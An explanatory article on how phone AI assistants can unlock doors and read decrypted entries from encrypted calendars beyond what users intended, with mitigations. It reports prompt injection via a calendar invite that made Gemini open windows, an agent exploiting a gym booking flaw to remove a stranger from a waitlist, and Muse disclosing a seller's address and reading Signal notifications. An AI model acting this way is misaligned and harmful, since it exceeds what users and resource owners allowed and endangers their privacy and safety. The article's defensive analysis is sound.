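# How a phone's AI assistant could open doors and read encrypted calendars without permission, and how to prevent it

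## What does it mean for an assistant to exceed its access?

An AI assistant is a consumer program that answers its user in ordinary language and acts for her through tools such as a calendar, a messaging app or a lock. Older chatbots wrote text or made images on request. *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, an October 2026 Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, describes newer products such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's "dots" as the same language models running in a loop, so they can act while the user is not looking. To be useful, they need access to accounts and devices that people used to operate themselves, and a phone gives access to many of these. It may carry the app for the front door, a mobile credential (a digital door key or access badge) for the workplace, and an end-to-end encrypted calendar, whose decryption keys stay on the user's own devices so that the company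 running the service cannot read the entries.

An assistant exceeds its access when it reads data or takes an action outside its scope, which is what the user and the resource's owner have allowed it to do for a given purpose. For example, an assistant can have a working key to an office door without having permission to open it for a particular visitor this afternoon. The user's permission is not always enough, because the employer decides who may open the office.

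A hypothetical tenant has a home-lock app, her office badge and an encrypted calendar on her phone. She is at work, her sink is leaking, and she asks her assistant to let a plumber in at three o'clock. News searches on 4 December 2026 found no public case of one assistant both opening a building and reading an encrypted calendar. Researchers and reporters have documented the components separately, and this example combines them on one phone.

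### From a request to an open door

At the centre of the assistant is a large language model, a statistical system that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot turn a bolt. Ordinary software around it does that, and the two work in a cycle:

1. The software assembles a text for the model. It contains the tenant's request, the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and any data that the task has brought in so far, such as a message from the plumber.
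2. The model writes a proposed action in a fixed format, with the name of a tool and its settings: unlock, front door.
3. The software carries out the proposal. It calls the lock company's service and attaches a login token, a string of characters that the service issued when the tenant connected her account and now accepts in place of her password.
4. The service checks the token, releases the lock and returns a result.
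5. The software adds that result to the text, and the model proposes a further action or writes a closing message to the tenant.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, lists much the same components: a model, tools, outside data, memory, and privileges to act.

The model's output is only a proposal until the third step, so a check at that point can still stop it. After that, the token authorizes the request. The lock company's service receives a valid request from the tenant's account, with no record of the sentence that led to it. At the fifth step, results come back as text and join the text that holds the tenant's request, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. The model receives a calendar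 entry, a plumber's message and a command from the tenant in one sequence of words.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Computer security distinguishes authentication from authorisation, though a login screen tends to combine them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Authorisation is granting access to a principal, the paper's term for the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use. A hotel receptionist authenticates a guest by checking their passport, then authorises them to enter room 12 by giving them a key card that opens only that room.

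An assistant usually acts under its user's identity. The token identifies the tenant, so the lock's log may look the same whether she or the assistant opened the door. The six agencies describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker acts through the identity of a company's purchasing agent. The audit logs look legitimate, and the company notices late. A valid login is therefore poor evidence that the assistant stayed within its scope.

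Software can also exceed its access if it checks a permission only once, at start-up, and keeps relying on the result after circumstances have changed. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every access to be checked, and wanted designers to be suspicious of any proposal to remember an earlier result. If the tenant approves the visit at noon and cancels it at two, software relying on the stored approval would still open the door at three.

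The access a system technically gives an assistant can also exceed what the user knew she was giving. Full Disk Access, a permission on Apple's Mac computers, is an example. According to Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, the permission covers every file on the machine, including the data of Mail, Messages and the Safari browser, and Apple cites backup software as one reason it exists. No app can grant itself the permission; the user has to add the app in the system settings. A backup program inspects files in order to copy them, while an AI assistant with the same permission can read them, interpret them and act on what it finds. A user who remembers the permission from her backup program has little reason to expect this difference.

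Apple came to a similar view in October 2026, when it wrote that some developers' use of the permission exposed data "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Days earlier, a columnist had reported that Muse watched the notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, and Meta had replied that such access is entirely opt-in. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that Apple then added a warning screen to a test version of macOS. The screen lists what users would allow by granting the permission, including reading, changing, deleting and exporting all of their data, but the permission still gives as much access as before.

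### What the plumber's visit requires

Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it as one of eight design principles and compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. A companion principle says that access should be off unless someone has switched it on, which makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in such a system tends to block a legitimate request, and somebody complains, whereas an error in a system that lists only what it forbids tends to allow something it shouldn't, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

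Applied to the tenant's request, the rule gives a short list.

| On the phone | What the task needs | What it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| Home-lock app | One unlocking of her front door at about three, and a reading of whether the door has locked again | Permanent codes, other doors, other hours, the record of who has come and gone |
| Messages or doorbell | A sign that the plumber has arrived | Her other conversations, or the power to write to other people in her name |
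| Encrypted calendar | Nothing, since she has given the time | Every entry |
| Office badge | Nothing | Any use at all |

The calendar row depends on her wording. If she had said "when the plumber comes", the assistant would have needed the time of that one entry, but still not the medical appointment the next morning. As an example of a permission that organisations set too broadly at the design stage, the six agencies describe a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The badge row would be the same whatever she said, because her employer issued the badge for her to use and she has no authority to lend it to a program, even by accident. If her flat is behind a shared street door, the same problem arises with her landlord.

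Least privilege is harder to apply to an assistant than to the programs of 1975. An administrator can work out in advance what access a program that only prints payslips needs, but an assistant gets a new task with every request, and it appeals to users because they don't have to set it up again each time. According to Krebs on Security (2026), OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life. Users who want that convenience will be inclined to grant full access once and leave it on.

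Revoking access later is only a partial remedy. Once the tenant disconnects the lock, the assistant can no longer open it, but disconnecting her calendar doesn't erase whatever the assistant has kept from reading it. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen.

### The confused deputy

A program's permissions can all be valid and still benefit the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of the company's billing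 file, which was in the same directory, and entered it as the output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. According to Hardy, the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular write. The compiler could not refuse all files in other directories, because users had good reasons to write there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The staff then added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some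 applications needed more than two.

Hardy also noticed that the compiler's output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. The same can happen on a phone without any change to the assistant's software. An assistant that summarises incoming messages can do limited harm if a message misleads it. Once the tenant connects her front door to the assistant, a misleading message can cause it to open the door.

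His own solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that permits specified actions on a specified resource. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would give it another for the output file. A capability both identifies the file and authorises writing to it, so a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

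If an assistant held only a capability to open the tenant's front door at three o'clock, it could not open the office, because no wording in a message can turn that capability into one for a different door. An impostor's message could still make it open the front door at three. This is harder to prevent in an assistant than in the compiler. Separate pieces of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. In a language model, the tenant's request and the stranger's message are in the same text, and no line of code records which of them produced the proposed action.

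In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capability systems differ fundamentally from access control, in which the system consults rules about who may do what. They also gave what they call the first formal characterisation of freedom from confused-deputy attacks, for programs in a formal language. They related it to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted input not influence trusted results. For the tenant, that requirement concerns what led the assistant to unlock the door as well as whether it had the right to.

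### Three causes of excess access

An assistant can end up outside its scope because the user granted more than she understood. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer turned up late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing of this at the time. He later learned that Muse could share the address because of an "always allow" permission from the day he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, which held his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or passing the address on. The tenant would be in a similar position if she approved a connector (an official link between the assistant and another service, which the user switches on) for opening her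 door, and it also allowed the assistant to issue new codes.

An outsider can also supply the instruction. In prompt injection, the outsider places text in data the assistant reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. Press.lv's *Он просто сказал искусственному интеллекту «спасибо» — и в доме сами открылись окна* describes a controlled demonstration in which a calendar invitation led Google's Gemini assistant to open windows. This is Hardy's confused deputy with a language model in the compiler's place. Even if the tenant granted exactly the access she meant to grant and the plumber's visit is genuine, a third person can choose which door opens by sending a message.

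An assistant can also exceed its access without a misunderstood grant or an attacker, by pursuing a legitimate goal through means that nobody approved. In August 2026 an Australian man asked his assistant to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and it used a flaw in the gym's booking system to reserve places months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the assistant discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and removed a stranger from the list. A missing authorisation check made this possible, but neither the stranger nor the gym had allowed it. In a notice that relays an ABC News report of the previous day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) adds that the user had not explicitly approved the step and that the assistant could not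 undo it. It classes the behaviour as specification gaming, the pursuit of a goal through a shortcut that defeats the intention behind it. Similarly, if the tenant's lock app failed at three o'clock, an assistant trying to let the plumber in might tell him where she keeps the spare key.

Robb's sale and the gym booking are both examples of overreach, an action outside the assistant's scope that no attacker caused, but no single cause fully explains Robb's experience. The broad permission explains the disclosure of his address, but not the error on another of his listings, where Muse seemingly suggested that he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error. A clearer permission screen might have kept his address private, but it would not have prevented the pricing error. Filtering hostile text out of incoming messages would not have helped in either sale or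 at the gym, since the accounts of those events mention no such text. To tell the causes apart afterward, an investigator needs to know what the user had agreed to and what text the model had read before it proposed the action. A lock's log, which records a valid token and an open door, does not include this information.

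## How can an assistant read an encrypted calendar without breaking the encryption?

The tenant's calendar includes a medical appointment on the morning after the plumber's visit. Encryption hides the appointment's title from the company that runs the calendar, but her phone decrypts it each time she opens the app. An assistant on the same phone doesn't need the key because it can read the decrypted title from the screen, a reminder or a shared database.

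End-to-end encryption guarantees that nobody except the sender and the intended recipient can learn anything about a message's content, even its first letter, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024). The guarantee doesn't cover who wrote to whom and when, and it doesn't stop a recipient from showing the message to somebody else. In a calendar, the sender and the recipient are often the same person using two devices.

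### One appointment on its way to the screen

Suppose the tenant uses Proton Calendar, an end-to-end encrypted service, and the clinic emails her an invitation from an ordinary calendar. The invitation therefore reaches Proton's mail server in readable form. According to Proton's description of the design, the server then encrypts it with the tenant's key and adds it to her calendar. If the clinic also used Proton, or if she typed in the appointment herself, a device would encrypt the title before it reached the server.

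When the tenant opens her calendar, her phone fetches the entry and decrypts it in layers. Her private key unlocks a random passphrase, the passphrase unlocks the calendar's key, and that key unlocks another one made for this event, which decrypts the title, place, description and guests. The layers let several people share a calendar without a separately encrypted copy of every event for each person. Proton says it aims to prevent the server, and anyone who gains access to it, from reading private content or forging events, but this aim doesn't cover other programs on the tenant's phone.

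Once the phone has decrypted the entry, readable copies can exist in several places. The app displays the entry on the screen and passes a reminder to the notification system. Some calendar apps also write their entries to a shared calendar store, a database the operating system keeps so that apps can share appointments. If the tenant switches on a connector between her calendar and her assistant, and the calendar company can read the entry, it can also go from the company's servers to the assistant's without passing through the phone.

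Readable data can also end up in backups. According to Apple's *iCloud data security overview*, Apple holds the keys to a phone's iCloud backup under the standard settings. Messages stored in iCloud are end-to-end encrypted, but if the user has also switched on backups, the backup contains a copy of the key to those messages. A calendar app would presumably have a similar weakness if it left readable entries in files that the backup copies. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection removes this weakness by keeping the backup keys only on the user's trusted devices. A backup without that setting gives the assistant no direct way in, but it does give the data to a company other than the one the tenant chose for her calendar.

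### Three kinds of encrypted calendar

Companies call a calendar "encrypted" whether only the user can decrypt it, her employer controls the keys, or the provider keeps them. The table draws on the companies' own descriptions: Proton's privacy policy of July 2025, Tuta's *Encrypt it all*, Google's *Learn about client-side encryption in Calendar* and Apple's overview of iCloud.

| Calendar | Who controls the keys | What the provider cannot read | What the provider can read |
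|---|---|---|---|
| Proton | The user | Title, description, location, guests | Start and end, time zone, repetition, times of creation and update, whether the event is cancelled |
| Tuta | The user | Every field, including times and reminders | Nothing in the entry, according to Tuta |
| Google Workspace with client-side encryption | The employer, through an outside key service | Description, attachments, video call | Title, location, time, guests |
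| iCloud | Apple | Nothing | Every field |

Proton and Tuta treat event times differently because of how they handle reminders. Proton's server uses the times to send notifications and find events efficiently. Tuta stores reminders on the user's devices, where the app issues the alerts, so its servers don't need the event times. This matters to some users because an appointment at the same hour every Tuesday afternoon can suggest a course of treatment, even without a title. Tuta's description is a vendor's claim about its own product, but users can check part of it by using their browser's developer tools to see what the web version sends.

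Google Workspace can encrypt a calendar event's description with keys that the employer holds, so that Google can't read it. The title has only Google's regular encryption, for which the employer doesn't hold the keys, so Google can read the word "oncology" there but not in the description. The feature is available only in certain business and education editions. It is off until an administrator enables it, as Google (2023) noted when it brought the feature to Android and iOS. It also protects the employer's secrecy more than the employee's. For example, if an encrypted event gets a new owner, the administrator has to grant that person permission to decrypt the description.

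iCloud is the easiest of the four to misjudge. A user who turns on Advanced Data Protection gets end-to-end encryption for her notes, photos and most reminders, and might reasonably expect the same for her calendar. Apple keeps the calendar keys regardless. Its reason is the Apple calendar's need to work with other companies' systems, which use a common standard, CalDAV, without built-in support for end-to-end encryption.

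These differences should matter a great deal when an assistant reads a calendar through a connector. Google's servers could supply the title and location of a work meeting but not its encrypted description, and Proton's could supply little beyond the times. This is an inference from where the keys are, and it would be wrong if the connector ran on the user's device and read entries after decryption. The differences largely disappear on the phone, because each app has to show its user a readable appointment.

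### What a calendar permission exposes

Android's shared store is called the Calendar Provider. Android Developers' *Calendar provider overview* describes it as a set of tables that apps can query once they have permission to read calendars. One table holds each event's title, place, description, times and repeat schedule. Others hold reminders and the guests' names and email addresses. The store can hold calendars from different accounts, such as Google and Microsoft Exchange. A separate permission lets an app add, change and delete events.

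The reading permission applies to calendar data in general. If the tenant grants it so that her assistant can check when the plumber is coming, the assistant can also read about the clinic. If her work calendar is on the phone, the assistant also gets the email addresses of everyone invited to her work meetings.

Apple divides access differently. Since iOS 17, an app can ask for write-only access, which lets it create events but not read any, even those it created, or full access, which lets it create, view, edit and delete events. Apple's *Accessing the event store* points out that there is no read-only level. An assistant that only answers "what am I doing at three?" therefore needs a permission that would also let it delete the tenant's appointments. Under the older, undivided permission, an approved app received every event on every calendar, including events that other apps had created,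 according to Apple's *Accessing Calendar using EventKit and EventKitUI*.

Both systems also let an app add an appointment without calendar permission. An Android app can open the user's calendar app with the form already filled in, and an iPhone app can show Apple's event editor, which runs outside the app. The user then checks the entry and saves it. This would be enough for an assistant that only adds appointments, but not for one that must first check when the user is free.

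These permissions apply to an encrypted calendar's entries only if the entries are in the shared store. An app can instead keep them in its own database, where a calendar permission doesn't apply. Tuta states that it never allows unencrypted data to be stored on the device, which would rule out a readable copy in the shared store. Google tells users to open encrypted descriptions in Google Calendar itself, so another app would probably find the title in the store but not the description. But if the tenant copies her encrypted appointments into the phone's built-in calendar, perhaps to see work and private life side by side, any app with full calendar access can read the copies.

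### The Reuters tests of November 2026

The best public evidence that an assistant can collect decrypted text from a phone concerns messages. A Meta employee was using Muse, Meta's AI agent, on her personal phone when it reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted app. She wrote in an internal post that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that he had found Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones. The Straits Times published the Reuters investigation that followed as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*.

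Reuters described the employee's post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI on society, and worked with them to reproduce what she had seen. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems. Muse bypassed Meta's connector tool and used permissions that it had received during setup:

- On an Android phone, it took the message text from the notifications. The permission involved is notification access, which lets one app read the notifications of other apps.
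- On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with the accessibility permission, which exists for assistive tools and lets an app read the screen and operate other apps.
- On an iPhone, the same requests failed because something blocked them.

IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* notes that the findings gave no sign that anyone had broken Signal's encryption. Muse read the messages after Signal had delivered and decrypted them for the recipient.

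Meta called the cases Reuters raised "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. It told Fortune that Android users must opt in to notification access, which any app may request, and that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm the choice on a settings screen (Ma, 2026, *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*). Google likewise said that people "must deliberately grant permissions" before an app can read Android notifications. But both Google and Apple told Reuters that they were considering changes to give users more control over what they authorise, and Apple changed macOS that same week.

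Meta's account conflicts with that of the colleague, who described the permission as a default. Both could be partly right if Muse's setup presented the Android permission as one step among several and people agreed without noticing what it covered. Meta also told Fortune that its employees have versions of Muse that the public doesn't, so the default the colleague described may not have applied to everyone. Neither point changes the test results. Meta's replies concerned who had allowed the access, and the testers found the same Android route that its own employee had described.

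The tests are weaker evidence about how Muse behaves when nobody asks it for private messages, because the testers explicitly requested the Signal texts, while the employee received her reminder without asking. Her post is one person's account of Muse acting unprompted, and the tests make it plausible by showing that Muse could access private messages.

### Which routes would also expose a calendar?

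Reuters and its partners tested messages, not calendars, so what follows is inferred from how each route works. Notification access would probably expose part of an encrypted calendar. A reminder usually shows an event's title and time, and an assistant with this permission could read both as soon as the reminder appeared. It would miss events without reminders, and it couldn't see next month's appointments until their reminders appeared. Tuta stores reminders locally, which keeps the information from its servers, but the phone still has to display something to the user. A calendar app that showed only "upcoming event" would reveal much less.

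An assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could see more, because it could open the calendar and page through it month by month, as the tenant would. The Mac test showed that this combination of permissions works on Signal, and a calendar app has no obvious property that would make its window harder to read. On the Android phone, Muse used notifications instead, so that result isn't evidence about reading a calendar from the screen.

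The iPhone result is less reassuring for calendars than for messages, because iOS has a permission that gives apps access to calendar data. An assistant that could not obtain a Signal message on an iPhone could still read the tenant's iCloud calendar, and any other calendar in the shared store, after she approved a single request. An encrypted calendar app that keeps its entries out of the store would avoid this, but on an Android phone its reminders could still reveal the title of an appointment.

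### When the decrypted entry goes to a cloud model

Many assistants rely on models that run in data centres, so a calendar entry that an assistant reads on the phone may also be sent elsewhere. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, raised this objection in March 2025. In remarks quoted in TechRadar's *Agentic AI has “profound” issues with security and privacy, Signal President says*, she said that an assistant with access to several apps would probably have to read their data "in the clear" and would almost certainly send it to a cloud server for processing. Encryption can protect the entry on its way to the server. But an ordinary model needs readable text, so the server decrypts the entry when it arrives, which lets the assistant's provider read an entry that was hidden from the calendar's provider.

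Companies' assurances often leave open whether the company itself can read the data. Meta has told users that each Muse agent runs in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud. That separates users' agents from one another but doesn't by itself keep data from Meta. In August, OpenAI introduced a plug-in that lets ChatGPT read and send messages in Apple's Messages app, and said that message content stays on the user's computer and is not saved on its servers. OpenAI still processes the conversation, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Make ChatGPT talk to your friends and family* notes, and a company's servers can handle a message in readable form without saving it.

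Knodel and colleagues set conditions under which AI processing of encrypted content may be compatible with end-to-end encryption. The model should run on the user's own device whenever possible. If it runs elsewhere, no third party may be able to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the content may be used only to fulfill that user's requests. They also rule out using the content to train models that other people share. They wrote about encrypted apps that add AI features, but the same conditions are a reasonable test for an assistant that reads somebody else's encrypted calendar. A conventional cloud service would fail this test even if the company carefully limited what it stored.

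Confidential computing is meant to meet the second condition. It protects data during processing, typically with hardware that isolates a computation from the rest of the server and from the people who operate it. Apple's version is Private Cloud Compute, which handles Siri requests too complex for the phone. Apple says that its servers don't retain users' data after processing and that outside researchers can inspect the system. If the design works as described, the tenant's appointment would be readable inside the protected computation for as long as the request took, but Apple's staff could not look at it, which is substantially stronger protection than a promise not to.

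Most users have to take Apple's claims on trust. Florian Schaub of the University of Michigan told Scientific American that consumers often lack the expertise to inspect code, but that publishing the specifications at least lets others test the claims. The magazine's article, *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, appeared in June 2026, before the new Siri's release. It also relayed a report that some of the processing might run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, and argued that the security of that arrangement would rest largely on Apple's word until Apple opened it to the same inspection.

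Even a perfect system of this kind protects the entry only from the people who run the server, and doesn't limit what the assistant does next. A model in Private Cloud Compute that has read about the tenant's medical appointment could still propose a message telling the plumber why she won't be home the following morning, and her phone could send it. The protection also covers only Apple's service, so it doesn't help the tenant if she gives another company's assistant access to the same calendar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats* reports a broader complaint from Signal that, under confidential computing, the AI providers would still decide how much privacy users get.

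### Do assistants undermine end-to-end encryption?

Microsoft's head of AI predicted that its Copilot assistant would do people's Christmas shopping after listening in on family group chats. In an interview, Signal's Meredith Whittaker listed what Copilot would need to do this, including access to a credit card, a browser, Signal and a calendar, and concluded that for Signal this would be "a kind of a backdoor". The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’* explains that if a program can read messages before encryption or after decryption, it hardly matters that nobody can read them in between. Signal has since started to block assistants from taking screenshots of its chats on phones, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*.

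Meta and Google reply that users choose to grant the access. Martin Shelton of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, who isn't enthusiastic about these products, makes the argument better. He calls this a problem of human trust more than of technology, because a contact could always take screenshots of a conversation and store them with any cloud company. End-to-end encryption has never stopped recipients from sharing what they receive. On this view, a user who shows her calendar to an assistant is sharing her own appointments, as she has always been free to do.

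"Backdoor" usually means a way to bypass a protection without the user's choice or control, so the word is misleading for access that the user knowingly switched on and can switch off. The tenant may sensibly decide that help with her schedule is worth letting a company process it. Her encryption would still prevent the calendar provider and anyone who broke into its servers from reading the entries.

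However, the argument from choice works only if the user knows what she chose. The employee in the Reuters report worked for the company that made the assistant. If even she could not tell that Muse had access to her notifications, a warning that people must grant it deliberately is not much of a safeguard. Shelton himself accepts that AI amplifies the risk. A friend has to decide to screenshot a particular message, while an assistant with notification access can read every message as it arrives.

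Consent is harder still when the data belongs to more than one person. The sister who wrote on Signal had not agreed to anything and had no way to know that Muse could read her message. Knodel and colleagues recommend that AI features in encrypted services stay off until users opt in, and they list consent from the whole group among the questions a provider has to settle. A calendar raises the same question whenever an entry has guests. The tenant can decide whether to share her own medical appointment with an AI company. But when a colleague confides in her by inviting her to a meeting about his sick leave, her permission settings determine whether the company receives that information too.

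## How can an assistant on a phone open a door?

To open a door, an assistant needs a lock that accepts its command, whereas reading a calendar takes only a readable copy of the entry. The tenant's phone may give the assistant three ways to open doors. The smart-home platform that controls her front door can send the lock a command from anywhere. A digital key in the phone's wallet app can open a door when the phone is near a reader. Her employer's access system may also have an app, or an interface for other software, that unlocks office doors remotely.

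| Route | Where the key is | What shows that the user is present | Who decides whether the door opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home lock on a platform | A login token or other credential on the platform, sometimes with a passcode | Nothing, unless the system asks for a code or an unlocked phone | The platform, then the lock |
| Wallet key at a reader | The phone | The phone is close to the reader and, under some settings, unlocked | The reader and lock, for people to whom the household or building manager has given keys |
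| Workplace system | A badge on the phone, or a login to the employer's system | Closeness for a badge, possibly only the login for a remote command | The employer's access system |

### A home lock behind a smart-home platform

Platforms such as Google Home, Samsung SmartThings and Apple Home let people control devices from many manufacturers in one app. Someone with a lock from Nuki, an Austrian manufacturer, can connect it to Google Home by signing in to their Nuki account and giving Google access. A command then goes from Google's servers to Nuki's and on to the lock, which turns its motor. Locks that support Matter, a common standard for smart-home devices, can instead receive commands through a hub in the home.

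Neither arrangement requires the tenant to be near the door. She can let in a plumber while she is at work, but a mistaken command also works from any distance.

A passcode adds some protection. According to Google, some Matter locks need one before they will lock or unlock remotely. The user can avoid typing it each time by turning on "one-tap unlock", which saves the passcode on that phone. After that, a tap on the button could come from any person or program operating the phone. An assistant with Android's accessibility permission could plausibly press the button as the user would.

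Android's home panel can also control locks, and the user has to unlock the phone before she can reach sensitive controls such as cameras, according to Google's *Control smart devices with your Android phone or tablet*. This protects against a stranger who picks up the phone, but much less against an assistant that acts while the tenant is using the phone, because she has already unlocked it.

The tenant could also give the plumber a code without involving the assistant. Google Home lets her create a guest passcode for one lock and limit it to certain dates. If she forgets to set a schedule, the code keeps working until she removes it, so the plumber could still get in after the visit.

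### A key in the phone's wallet

A wallet key works differently because the phone has to communicate with a reader at the door. Until recently, how they did this depended on who made the phone and the lock. In February 2026, the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group that includes Apple, Google and Samsung, released a common standard called Aliro. AppleInsider describes it as essentially an open version of Apple's Home Key.

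Aliro relies on asymmetric cryptography, which pairs a secret private key with a public key that others can use to check signatures. In a typical exchange of this kind, the door's reader sends the phone a new random number, the phone signs it with its private key, and the reader checks the signature with the public key. A recording of one exchange won't open the door later, because the reader will send a different number. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Introducing Aliro 1.0* (2026) notes that the system works without network coverage, for example in underground garages.

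The standard supports three ways for the phone and reader to communicate:

- Near Field Communication (NFC), which works over a few centimetres, lets the user tap the phone on the reader.
- Bluetooth Low Energy allows the user to start the exchange from farther away.
- Bluetooth combined with ultra-wideband, a radio technology that can measure distance precisely, opens the door as the user approaches.

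Google began adding Aliro home keys to its Wallet app in November 2026. According to Dawn.fi's *Google Wallet laajenee älylukkoihin* (2026), a tap opens the door by default even when the phone's screen is locked, if someone has unlocked the phone within the past few hours. Hands-free opening is off until the user turns it on. Users can also require the phone to be unlocked before the door opens, according to Infobae's *Ahora te deja abrir tu casa con el celular* (2026).

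The default is a compromise. For a few hours after the tenant last used her phone, a thief who knew her address could open the door without the phone's PIN.

Other wallet keys have different defaults. Google's *Residential keys* covers managed buildings, where the property manager issues the key. By default, the resident has to wake and unlock her phone to use it, but she can change that setting. The shared street door of the tenant's building could therefore have a stricter default than her own front door. In MacRumors' *Nuki Keypad 2 NFC Brings Aliro-Powered Tap-to-Unlock Home Key Support*, the reviewer opened a Nuki lock by tapping a locked iPhone on its keypad.

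A Google home key belongs to the home rather than to a particular lock, so it opens every compatible lock there. Google also copies it to the user's other compatible Android phones. The key stops working if she leaves the household in the Google Home app. She can't yet use Aliro to send the plumber a key, because the Alliance has left secure key sharing for a later version.

A wallet key would be much harder for an assistant to misuse than a platform command. While the tenant is at work, her phone is out of range of her front door, so the assistant can't use the key to open it. The protection is weaker when she is near home, because an assistant that can operate her apps might turn on hands-free opening or start a Bluetooth exchange. This is an inference from how the settings work, and neither Google nor the Alliance describes such a case.

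However, a lock that accepts a wallet key can often be controlled remotely too. Google requires users to set up the lock in Google Home, with a compatible hub, before they can add its key to Wallet. Samsung's *Your Galaxy Is Your New Front Door Key* (2026) similarly describes Samsung Wallet storing the key while SmartThings provides remote control and automations. A tenant who buys such a lock only to unlock her door by tapping her phone may also be connecting the door to a platform that her assistant can reach.

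### An office door and the employer's system

At the office, the tenant may tap the same phone on a similar reader, but her employer decides whether the door opens. In a common design, the reader sends her badge's identifier to a controller, a small computer that checks it against a list of people, doors and hours. If it finds a match, the controller releases the lock. If she leaves the company, her employer can remove her from the list without touching her phone.

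Some access systems also let an authorised employee unlock a door from an app, or let other software do so through a cloud interface. An assistant could operate the app on the employee's phone or send a request with a login token. The doors it could open would depend on whose login it had, which might cover the main entrance for a receptionist or every door in the building for an administrator. A remote request may be evidence only that somebody once logged in, unless the system also checks the phone's location or asks for a fresh confirmation.

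There is much less evidence about offices than about homes. Google publishes rules for what Gemini may do with a home lock, but each employer chooses and configures its own access system and has little reason to publish the details. Aliro covers both offices and homes, but its standard exchange between a phone and a reader doesn't determine which software may send remote commands. Google limits Gemini's connection to Google Home to personal accounts, so little can be inferred about a workplace system from its rules for that connection. Whether the tenant's assistant could open her office depends on how her employer's system is set up.

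### What Gemini, Alexa and Siri will unlock

Google Assistant, Google's older voice assistant, could unlock doors. *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant*, a guide from the smart-home hub maker Homey, explains that users set a PIN and chose which devices it protected. The assistant then asked for the PIN before unlocking a protected door.

Gemini had tighter limits at first. Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted Google's warning that Gemini couldn't perform some actions on "gates, cameras, locks, doors, and garage doors" in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, and took this as a sign that Google had given at least some thought to prompt injection.

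Users noticed the difference when Gemini replaced the older assistant. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, the user ElPell described no longer being able to open a garage door from a smartwatch while cycling. A Google community specialist replied that Gemini blocks actions that could compromise home security, and suggested switching back to Google Assistant, which still allowed them. ElPell switched on both phone and watch, so voice commands could still open the garage despite Gemini's restriction.

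The basic refusal was still in place in 2026. In April, Google said on its help page that Gemini couldn't help with some security actions, "like unlocking a door for you", or complete any that needed a PIN. In June, Nuki told its users that Google Home didn't support locking or unlocking by voice, and blamed the switch to Gemini. Google (2026) announced many new voice controls in its release notes up to 8 June, but not spoken unlocking.

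In April 2025, Gemini could not run routines, sequences of actions that the user sets up in advance, according to T3. A year later, Google's help page stated that Gemini could start a routine on an Android phone from a spoken or typed command, skipping any action it didn't support. By then, Gemini could also control "non-sensitive" devices, such as lights, from a locked phone, as Droid Life's *Now Everyone Can Control Smart Home Devices With Gemini App* reported.

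It is unclear whether Google considers spoken unlocking too dangerous, as the community specialist said, or hasn't built PIN support into Gemini, as Nuki's notice suggests. If PIN support is just missing, an update could add it, and the tenant's assistant could then open a door it had previously refused to open. She wouldn't need to make a new connection, because linking Google Home to Gemini gives the assistant access to all the homes and devices her account controls, including any she adds later.

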